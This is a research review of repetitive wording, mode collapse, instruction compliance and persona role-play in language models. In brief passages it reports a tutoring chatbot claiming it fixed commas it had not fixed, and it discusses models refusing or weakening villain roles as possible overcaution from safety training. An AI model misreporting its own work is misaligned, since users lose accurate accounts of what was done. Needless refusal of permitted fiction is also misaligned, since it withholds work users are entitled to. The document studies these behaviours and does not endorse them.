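Most studies of overused wording measure what models write by default and do not ask them to stop. *Antislop* (2025) divides a pattern's frequency in model text by its frequency in human text. In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Google's Gemma 3 12B, some patterns appeared up to 85,000 times as often as in human writing. A ratio this high can come from a modest number of uses if people hardly ever write the phrase. In some models, "It's not X, it's Y" constructions were up to 6.3 times as common as in human writing. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a collection of texts written by models from several companies, "testament to" occurs 222 times per million words, or about once in 4,500 words, so most short answers would not contain it.

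Not every model overuses the negated contrast. In *SlopBench* (2026), the median model used it no more often than people did in three of four kinds of writing. The em dash had the largest gap between models and people, although the age of the human texts makes that comparison unreliable.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", *bushi X, ershi Y*. Five commercial models answered 1,061 Chinese prompts and used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference. The researchers also checked 307 of these uses in context, asking whether there was already a reason to consider X and whether rejecting it added information. For example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has just upgraded the CPU without success, but pointless if nothing has suggested that the CPU is the bottleneck.

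Of the 307 uses, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and only 1.3% were wrong. In the human texts, 33.3% were unneeded, based on only 33 examples. A blanket ban on the construction would therefore remove many good sentences. An instruction to remove only the unneeded uses requires the model to judge each one, so it is harder to follow and check than a ban.

The clearest test of telling models to avoid an overused choice concerns the names of fictional characters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and measured repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. Under ordinary prompts, this chance averaged about 7%, and Elara and Elias were among the most common names.

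Telling models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models, and the average change was too small to distinguish from chance. This may be because the names models overuse are not clichés in human writing. None of the most frequent English names in the stories was among the hundred most popular in the American birth register. If a model learned from human text which names are trite, the instruction could lead it to avoid "John" and use "Elara".

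Giving each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and telling it not to use them worked much better. Repetition fell to under 2%, and the listed names almost disappeared. Most of the remaining repetition came from newly frequent names, such as Hemlock, which Gemma used 44 times. The names also became stranger. In the English stories, the share of characters with a first name from the register fell from 52% to 20%. A user who wanted names that were both varied and natural would therefore be only partly satisfied.

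### Lists and length limits

In Freeburg's essays, models dropped markdown formatting much more readily than em dashes when told to. Without a style instruction, GPT-4.1 produced 6.27 headings, bullets and similar features per 1,000 words. When told not to use markdown, it and ten other models produced none, while Claude Haiku 3.5 still produced 0.9 per 1,000 words. A single essay is an easy case because the word "essay" already suggests continuous prose, so these results are weaker evidence about long technical conversations, where lists are more natural.

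Exact length limits are harder for models to follow than approximate ones. The recent commercial models described earlier missed a requested length by roughly a tenth on average, which is fine for "about 500 words" but could break "at most 500". In an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 announcement, the user asks for six words in every reply. GPT-5 acknowledged the rule in six words, but when asked where to travel in the summer, it suggested Japan in six words and then added several more sentences. Its next reply had six words again. GPT-5.1 kept to the limit throughout. OpenAI chose this example to advertise the new model, so it doesn't show how common the lapse was.

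### Why a ban can fail

Naming a forbidden item may weaken some bans, but it did not outweigh them in these experiments. A common explanation for why prohibitions fail is that they put the forbidden item into the model's context. "Do not rhyme" contains the word "rhyme", which could make rhyming text more likely. Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest a similar effect to explain why the request to avoid clichés did nothing. Their other results count against this, because the failed request didn't mention any particular name, while the list that worked contained all 20. Naming the em dash also reduced its use in all four models that Freeburg tested, and the Whitman poems rhymed although the standard prompt never mentioned rhyme.

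The one apparent exception is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which used proper names in only 12% of its stories under ordinary prompts. When given a list of forbidden names, it avoided them but named characters far more often, using Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. The list seems to have prompted the model to include names in its stories.

Another explanation is that compliance decays as a text or conversation gets longer, because the instruction makes up less of the context and the model's own writing makes up more. Any lapse in that writing also becomes an example for the model to continue. Freeburg's longer essays, on three topics at a target of 5,000 words, provide some support. Under a direct ban, GPT-4.1 used 6.97 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with 3.86 in the shorter essays. Its rate without any ban also rose, from 11.51 to 14.03, so the ban removed about two-thirds of the dashes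 in the shorter essays but only half in the longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 used none under the ban at either length, so decay is not inevitable. Decay also can't explain why the user who asked for a dash to be removed from one sentence immediately got another.

Some failures need no decay at all, because a habit such as the em dash consists of many small choices. If a model complies with probability p at each of n opportunities, and the choices are independent, the chance of a completely clean text is

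$$P(\text{clean}) = p^n$$

If a model follows an instruction 99% of the time, and a text contains 100 independent opportunities to break it, only about 37% of texts (0.99¹⁰⁰) will follow it throughout, even though the average text contains one lapse.

| Compliance at each opportunity | 10 opportunities | 100 opportunities | 500 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
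| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Suppose that a 1,000-word essay has 100 places where an em dash would fit. GPT-4.1's 3.86 dashes under the ban would then mean that it avoids the dash about 96% of the time at each place, and only about 2% of its essays would have no dashes. The model would seem to the user to have ignored the instruction, even though the instruction had removed most of the dashes.

Real lapses are probably not independent. If a model ignored the ban completely in one text out of 100 and obeyed it in the rest, its average compliance would be 99%, and 99% of the texts would be clean. Average rates like Freeburg's can't distinguish this pattern from lapses spread across many texts, so evaluators should also report the share of texts with no lapse.

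This arithmetic explains rhyme less well. ChatGPT's failed poems rhymed from start to finish, not just occasionally by accident, as if the first few lines had settled the form. Branwen suspects that reward training taught the model to stay with a form it could reliably get right, because tokens contain little information about how words sound. That would also explain why 17 unrhymed examples had so little effect, but it remains a guess.

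Revision can help a lot when lapses are scattered. If a second pass catches nine lapses in ten, compliance at each opportunity rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the share of texts with 100 opportunities that have no lapses rises from 37% to 90%. A developer can remove every em dash with search and replace, although some of the resulting sentences may read badly. Finding an unneeded "not X, but Y" requires a person or model that can tell whether anyone had suggested X.

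## Sameness across repeated answers

Mode collapse is the narrowing that makes the names Elara and Elias recur in model-written fiction. The term comes from image generators that learn to produce only a few kinds of picture. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Branwen's website, describes it as a side effect of preference-learning methods such as RLHF. Researchers have disputed that cause since 2022, and base models can repeat themselves too, so it is safer to define mode collapse by the answers alone.

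Two answers are lexically alike if they share words and phrases, and semantically alike if they make the same point, whatever the words. Answers can also be alike across models, so that a user who switches from one company's model to another's gets much the same answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Artificial Hivemind*. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Models can also share an idea while varying the words, and a program that only looks for repeated phrases won't detect this.

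### The effective number of answers

Counting the different answers a model gives says little about its variety, because it may give one of them nearly every time. The effective number of answers takes their shares into account:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of answers of type i, and H is the entropy measured with natural logarithms. If H is measured in bits, the base is 2 instead of e. The effective number is the number of equally common answer types that would have the same entropy. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give an entropy of 0.64 and an effective number of about 1.9, so these answers are slightly less varied than answers split evenly between two types.

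| Shares of the different answers | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 2.0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.9 |
| 87%, and thirteen others at 1% each | 2.1 |
| Ten answers at 10% each | 10.0 |

The first and third rows have almost the same effective number but describe very different models, so the share of the most common answer is worth reporting too. Researchers also have to decide which answers count as the same. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow past like water" are worded differently but arguably express the same idea.

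Invalid answers can also inflate measured variety, as when a model asked for European capitals names Sydney. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the effective number over valid answers only, divides it by the number of valid answers that exist, and separately reports how often the model's output is valid.

### The 2022 post and its correction

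The term "mode collapse" became popular for language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who then worked at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus compared text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, with davinci, an older base model. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on the next token. Janus then rewrote the middle of a reply to say that people who believed in bugs were mistaking shadows for substance. The model continued from there and still ended with the same sentence, word for word, about leaving the matter to the individual.

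When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, but text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. Rewording the prompt changed the most likely number, usually to 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. People also have favourite numbers, so Janus tried prompts in which a fair die had supplied the number. The answers were still lopsided, and became fairly even only when the prompt imitated a Python session.

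Janus found it harder to explain why the model kept ending one story the same way. The prompt was the start of a tale, in the style of the forum 4chan, about a lawyer hired to represent Google's chatbot LaMDA. In version after version, the narrator walked out just as the plot was starting. Instruction data probably contained few such stories, so the model was unlikely to have copied the ending from that data.

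The title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed the collapse to RLHF. Eleven days after publication, Janus reported that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002 but had fine-tuned it on answers that people had rated highly. The post's observations still stood, but they were now evidence about a different kind of training. Janus continued to think that RLHF could have the same effect, partly because Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a model that OpenAI trained too hard to maximize a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories turned into descriptions of wedding parties, whatever their opening.

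In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture argued that RLHF was not the distinctive cause. They found no preference for 97 in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Across four prompts, they found no consistent difference in entropy between the base, fine-tuned and RLHF models. They pointed out that ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks the KL penalty that restrains RLHF. Somebody also walked out in six of the ten versions of the lawyer story they generated with davinci, although they used a temperature of 0.3, which favours the most likely continuation in any model.

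This was useful but limited evidence against blaming RLHF alone. Two of the four prompts imitated computer sessions, where training on conversations may have little influence. The entropy of a single number also can't show whether a model's stories all end the same way. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) analyzed 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write as different authors. OpenAI had disclosed too little about those versions for anyone to isolate the cause.

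### Base models compared with their tuned versions

Open models allow a better test because researchers can compare a base model with versions trained from it. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) took the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and compared each with Meta's chat version and three versions trained with the Tülu recipe: one with SFT only, one with DPO, and one with the full sequence.

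They first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base models' answers were far from evenly spread, and 7 was the most common. The tuned models preferred 7 much more strongly, and a standard measure of distance from an even spread was roughly ten times as large or more for them. Meta's chat model answered 7 most of the time.

Asking for ten numbers in one reply made the totals more even, and three of the four tuned 70B models came closer to an even spread than the base model did. But they did so by avoiding repeats. Random lists of ten most often contain three repeated numbers, as did the base models' lists, while the tuned models' lists most often contained none. A model can avoid repeating its earlier answers when they are in its context, but independent requests don't include them.

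West and Potts then tested the models in two games where being predictable is a disadvantage, rock paper scissors and a game of hide and seek. The opponent was a program that could read the models' move probabilities and choose the best reply. Knowing these probabilities gives no advantage against a player who moves completely at random. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70B models.

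| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, with DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The model with SFT alone stayed closest to the base model, which suggests that both SFT and the later stages contribute to the difference. Karouzos and colleagues examine this stage by stage in Olmo 3. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

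In the last experiment, people compared four-line poems by the 70B base model and two of the tuned models. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant, and its poems ranked low in overall preference. This is weaker evidence about sameness, because people judged individual poems rather than how similar each model's poems were to one another. The contests were also small, with only five poems per model on each topic.

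Newer tests have confirmed the result for random choices in many more models. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability a model gives to every number in the range instead of sampling answers. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model spread its probability less evenly. Ansari measured unevenness as the share of probability that would have to move to make the spread even. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, choosing from 1 to 30, this share rose from 0.135 to 0.966 after tuning, with practically all the probability on 17. The base models saw two worked examples before the question and the tuned models did not, so some of the difference may come from the prompts.

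Most tuned models chose 7 when picking from 1 to 10, but on wider ranges no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tests. Most of them had instead learned the same idea of what a random number looks like, so they hardly ever chose the first or last number in the range and avoided multiples of ten, which the base models chose about as often as other numbers. A model can therefore repeat the same answer very often even when other models favour different ones.

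*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) comes closest to settling the old argument about RLHF. The researchers asked models for draws from five simple distributions and measured how far the results were from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance rose from 0.19 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.34 in the tuned version, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. It also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, whose developers describe its training as SFT without RLHF.

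In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, did slightly better than its base model. So the collapse can happen without RLHF, as the 2023 post argued, but training on preferences can make it worse.

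Commercial models' answers are no more varied. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Story-writing models similarly replaced forbidden names with other names that they then overused. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) extends such tests to eleven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, and to statistical distributions such as the bell curve. According to Banayeeanzade and colleagues, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

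### Why a higher temperature doesn't bring the answers back

Raising the temperature to 1.4, which seems the obvious remedy, made little difference when Janus tried it on "are bugs real?" At 1.9, the replies still followed the usual template at first, but soon became incoherent.

Part of the difficulty is that the most likely answer can be far more likely than any other. On some of the distributions Jang and colleagues tested, GPT-4o's first choice was more than a million times as likely as its second. Raising the temperature to 2, the maximum OpenAI allows, reduces a ratio of 1.2 million to one to about 1,100 to one. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of nearly 17.

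Raising the temperature also makes bad continuations more likely, along with good ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that in all 14 models they examined, a few valid tokens hold most of the probability, while the other valid tokens rank far lower, mixed with invalid ones. A higher temperature therefore moves much of the probability to invalid tokens. Top-k, top-p and similar cut-offs can't separate the two groups, so a strict cut-off discards many valid tokens and a loose one admits invalid ones.

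These losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a cut-off strict enough to exclude nonsense also removes a fifth of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11% of the valid texts can still be generated (0.8¹⁰). Larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its reanalysis

Random numbers are an artificial test. Jiang and colleagues tested whether models also repeat themselves on questions that people really ask. They collected about 26,000 questions from chatbot logs, each with many possible good answers, including requests for stories, slogans and ideas. They then gave 100 of these questions to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each question from each model.

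The researchers compared answers by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related meanings near each other. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for nearly identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 across pairs of models. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2.

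The study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map, 50 answers from each of 25 models formed two visible groups. Answers in the larger group compared time to a river, and those in the smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the request with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The other metaphors formed a long tail rather than a second group, with sculptors in 18.4% of answers, pickpockets in 16.4%, weavers in 13.6%, and many rarer images. The shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the answers from 43 models that they obtained from Jiang and colleagues, a river appeared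 in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

Across all the metaphors, the effective number was 6.2, but much of that variety came from 132 answers that offered several metaphors each, mostly written by five of the models. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number fell to 1.86 and the river's share rose to 85.1%. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim, because each model's own answers varied less, on average, for time than for any of the other eleven topics tested, which included love, silence and food.

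In their reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the similarity scores. Two answers to the same question are bound to be more alike than two answers to unrelated questions, even if they share only their subject. The researchers therefore compared answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In one of the original experiments, 61.2% of all pairs did. That is roughly two to three times the rate for different ideas, which is a real excess but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated questions implied.

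Neither study has a human baseline. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a thousand people given the same prompt might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Jiang and colleagues had also tried min-p sampling, a cut-off method meant to increase variety, but most pairs stayed similar. In the version quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, they concluded that solutions were needed in training. In another version of their paper, they more cautiously describe training as one part of the remedy and say that the unrelated pairs are not a matched baseline. The failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other remedies, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed that changing the prompt can make a difference. They tried five alternative wordings, such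 as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most models would say and then do something else. All five generally increased the spread of the embeddings.

It is less clear whether the models produced more distinct ideas. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, and that rise could be due to chance. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were still good.

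The evidence therefore supports the claims that models repeat themselves heavily on some open-ended questions and that models from different companies often give the same answers. The same seems true of newer models. In the 15-model test, the average similarity among answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the earlier study. Nobody has shown that models are less varied than people answering the same questions, or that only retraining could reduce the repetition.

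### When one answer is what the user wants

Some narrowing is an improvement. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model's information makes it 80% likely. A model that samples its replies might say "yes" in 80% of its answers and "no" in the other 20%, and it would then be right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Always saying "yes" would raise that to 80%. Saying "probably" every time would be better still, because it gives every user the same correct impression of the evidence. A model that does this is working as it should, even though its effective number of answers is very low.

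This argument holds for most factual questions, and for calculations and code, where the user wants the model's best answer. People who use base models for these tasks often lower the temperature for the same reason. A fall in entropy after training is therefore not in itself a sign of damage. But the argument applies only when the repeated answer is a good one. For example, text-davinci-002 was consistently evasive when asked "Are bugs real?", a question with a plain answer.

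The argument fails when the request is for a random choice. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so it was using the probabilities, but only to pick the more likely answer. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of its answers. Always giving the most likely answer is also a losing strategy in rock paper scissors, although West and Potts suggest that this predictability could be good for safety, since unpredictable play is most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

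Repeating the same answer is also a problem when researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, describing a different person in each prompt and adding up the replies. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using questions from American opinion surveys, and repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each. The answer never changed in 57% of the combinations. The descriptions gave only six characteristics, such as age, income and party, and people who share all six still disagree with one another, even though each of them might answer consistently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined answers were 0.46 away from the real survey results.

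GPT-4o did much better when the researchers asked it once for the percentages, without describing any person. The distance fell to 0.22, so the model had information about the range of opinion that its individual answers didn't reflect. Verbalized sampling, a prompting method that asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, relies on the same difference between stated probabilities and individual answers. An ordinary program can then make the random draw. This works best when the list of possible answers is short. The number of valid stories grows exponentially with their length, so neither a person nor a model can list them all.

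## Personalities and personas that are hard to elicit

Some researchers use language models to stand in for survey respondents, and users ask them to play a blunt critic, a villain for a story or a struggling pupil to practise teaching on. Chat models adopt some of these characters readily, but they play others weakly or revert to the usual helpful assistant.

Asking a model for a trait can leave its output unchanged for several reasons. The model may be unable to show the trait. It may already show the trait so strongly that there is no room for more, as when a user tells a courteous assistant to be courteous. Or it may be able to show the trait but openly refuse or substitute something milder.

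### An audit of 53 traits

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. To find the vector for sarcasm, researchers instruct the model to be sarcastic, have it answer a set of questions, and average its activations over the answers. They do the same with an instruction to avoid sarcasm and subtract the second average from the first. For activation steering, they add a multiple α of this vector to the activations h:

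$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v$$

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied this method to 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100, first without steering and then at increasing strengths. The researchers called a trait natural if its unsteered score was at least 70 and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They called it intractable if it started below 70 and gained no more than 10, or if the model would not produce the contrasting answers needed to build a vector.

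| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Primary-school teacher (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Task-performing agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The count of general traits for gpt-oss-20b is only 18 because it omits "evil". The model refused to write any examples when the instruction contained that word.

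All nine agent traits, including resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. A developer who asks for a more goal-oriented agent may see little change because the model already behaves that way. Of the 17 clinician traits, a psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven as desirable. Six of those, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was. The exception was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist approved of only in moderation. This agreement on 16 of 17 traits suggests that the models' defaults follow professional norms, although it rests on one person's judgment.

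Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles, and the effect on hyperbole was the largest in both models. The models differed most on the general traits, but because they come from different companies, we can't tell from this comparison which part of their training was responsible.

The intractable class also mixes traits that a model lacks with traits that it declines to show. The refusal to write "evil" examples is clearly the second kind, and OpenAI probably intended it. A low score that barely moves is harder to interpret, since the model might lack the trait or the vector might be poor. The class boundaries are also rough, since moving the 10-point threshold to 5 or 15 changes the labels of up to ten traits per model. Finally, gpt-oss-20b scored the answers, including its own.

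### What steering activations shows about prompting

The audit's classes are based on comparing steered answers with unsteered ones, so "steerable" here does not mean that a user can get the trait by asking. The two are partly related because the vectors come from prompted answers. If the model had never shown any sarcasm when instructed to, there would have been no contrast from which to build a sarcasm vector. But a vector can push a trait further than an instruction does, and an instruction can work even when the vector is badly estimated. The audit also measured only increases, so it doesn't show whether a user struggling with a default could get a less empathetic clinician or a less goal-oriented agent.

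A higher trait score after steering may also reflect damage to the answer. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered three models towards and away from seven traits while the models answered school questions. For many traits, steering Qwen3-4B in either direction lowered the quality of its answers, rather than having opposite effects. Even steering towards "serious" and "factual" made them worse. Some answers contained invented evidence or contradicted themselves. Steering had little effect on the larger Qwen3-32B.

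Personas usually combine several traits. Zeng and colleagues tested such combinations by adding two trait vectors at once to Qwen3-8B. Of the 171 possible pairs of general traits, 64 produced both traits. In 67 pairs one trait dominated, and in 40 both became much weaker. All 40 consisted of two steerable traits, so traits that are easy to elicit separately can still interfere with each other.

### Unusual combinations of views

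Combinations of traits can also be hard to elicit because they are uncommon among people. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) calls a persona incongruous if people in its demographic group are less likely than others to hold its stated view, such as a political liberal who wants more military spending. Yet 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

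One study paired views from American opinion surveys with groups likely or unlikely to hold them, then asked seven models to write statements that a group member with that view would make. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the requested view.

| Topic | Usual combination | Unusual combination |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

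The average gap was 9.7 percentage points. When the models failed, they sometimes gave the group's stereotypical view, even though the prompt stated the opposite view.

These were models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the pattern still helps identify causes. Models trained with RLHF expressed the requested view more often than models with SFT alone (90.3% against 81.1%), though their portrayals had up to 58.2% less variety in meaning. A small Tülu 2 model trained only with SFT had the widest political gap, with its score falling from 90.0% to 63.8%. The problem can therefore arise without preference training. Safety training is also an unlikely cause, since portraying a liberal who favours military spending isn't dangerous. The results fit stereotyped training text better, because a model trained mostly on text where liberals argue for one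 side will assign a low probability to the other side after the word "liberal".

A more recent paper, *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026), starts from the same problem but offers less direct evidence of it. The researchers gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the backstories of survey respondents and asked the models to predict each person's answers. With prompting alone, average accuracy was 27% to 29%. Training additional components to represent the persona raised it to between 38% and 41%. These averages combine people with usual and unusual views, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from people with unusual views. The researchers did separate the two groups for free-text answers, and the prompted models' answers overlapped equally little with the reference answers for both.

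### Villains who lose their subtlety

Fictional villains are a better test of the safety explanation. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had 18 models and model settings play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt described the model as an expert actor and supplied the character's profile and a scene. Another language model listed where the performance departed from the profile. Scores started at 5, fell with the number and severity of these departures, and rose slightly with the length of the dialogue.

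| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

When the models failed to play a villain well, they usually played the part crudely rather than openly refusing, which would be easy to recognise. In one scene, a cunning fairy queen tries to charm her way into the tower of a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with insults and threats. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept more of the scheming and had the highest villain score, 2.96. Letting the models reason before answering did not help.

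Yi and colleagues blame models' poor portrayal of villains on safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. They note that Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, did worse on villains than their general ability would suggest. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored even lower than Claude Opus 4.1, and reputation is a poor measure of how a company trained its model. The largest drop in scores came with egoists, who are selfish without being malicious, and there is little safety reason to avoid playing a selfish character.

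The results for individual traits don't clearly favour the safety explanation either. Villains described as cruel had an average penalty of 3.33, while the average for villains described as loyal was 3.74, though only 23 villains were in the loyal group. Subtle manipulation may be harder to write than rage. The study included no base models, so it can't separate a lack of skill from an effect of training. If safety training is the cause, it affects more than it needs to, since a scheming queen in a fantasy novel poses little danger.

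### Pupils who know too much

Trainee teachers can practise on simulated pupils, and test designers would like to try out questions on them. Both uses require the model to make a child's mistakes. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren who had taken reading tests. The models were asked for the answer of a typical 10- to 11-year-old and told that the pupil might be wrong. The children answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, and the models between 95.6% and 98.5%. Newer and more capable models were less realistic. Random guessing scored 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the children's than any model's.

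The request itself may cause part of this failure. Suppose 69% of children answer each question correctly. The typical child's answer to every question is then the right one, so a model that always gives the typical answer will score 100%. This is the same problem as GPT-4o choosing A every time when told to choose it with probability 0.7.

Balog and Bakken had more success limiting the information the model could use than asking it to act as if it lacked that information. In their system, the model first extracts a few statements from the text and then has to answer from those alone. This brought its scores closer to the children's.

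A more detailed description of the pupil might also help. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils whose prompts listed what they knew, how they reasoned and which misconceptions they should keep. The researchers collected 130 conversations with teachers in which the model broke its profile at least once. Most of these lapses made the pupil too competent. The researchers then recreated some of the situations to see whether the lapses recurred.

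GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupils, repeated its lapses in a subtraction exercise in 61.7% of attempts when given only the teacher's question. Adding the earlier conversation raised the rate to between 70% and 90%. In a science exercise, it raised the rate from 21.6% to between 33% and 47%. These situations were chosen because the model had already failed in them, so the figures don't show how often simulated pupils lapse in general. The researchers suggest that a teacher's questions lead the model towards a good answer when the pupil's profile requires a bad one.

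In this study, more capable models generally followed the profile more closely, the reverse of what Balog and Bakken found. The difference may come from the instructions. A stronger model can follow a specific misconception more faithfully, but "5th grader" doesn't specify which mistakes to make.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can't "unknow" what it has learned, so its expertise still shapes its answers. This can't fully explain the failures, because more capable models know more but leaked less in Xu and colleagues' tests. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a broader "competence paradox", in which habits of helpfulness and reasoning override the instruction to be a weak pupil. It also cites teachers who criticized simulated pupils' manner rather than their knowledge, finding them too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in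 their language.

### Customers who are too polite

Models show similar manners when they play ordinary customers, which companies have them do to test automated assistants. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated customers' messages contained words such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of real customers' messages. Telling the model to be less polite helped somewhat. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) counted 29.0% of human messages as short but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), people needed 40% fewer words than any of the simulators, and assistant models prompted to play users revealed too much of what they wanted in their first message.

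One conversation in *MIMESIS* (2026) shows how the assistant's habits can carry over into the user's role. An English learner was practising small talk with a chatbot, which claimed to have corrected some missing commas but hadn't. The real learner accepted the explanation and carried on chatting. Three leading models playing the learner all pointed out the mistake, which was sensible but is how an assistant checking a text would respond.

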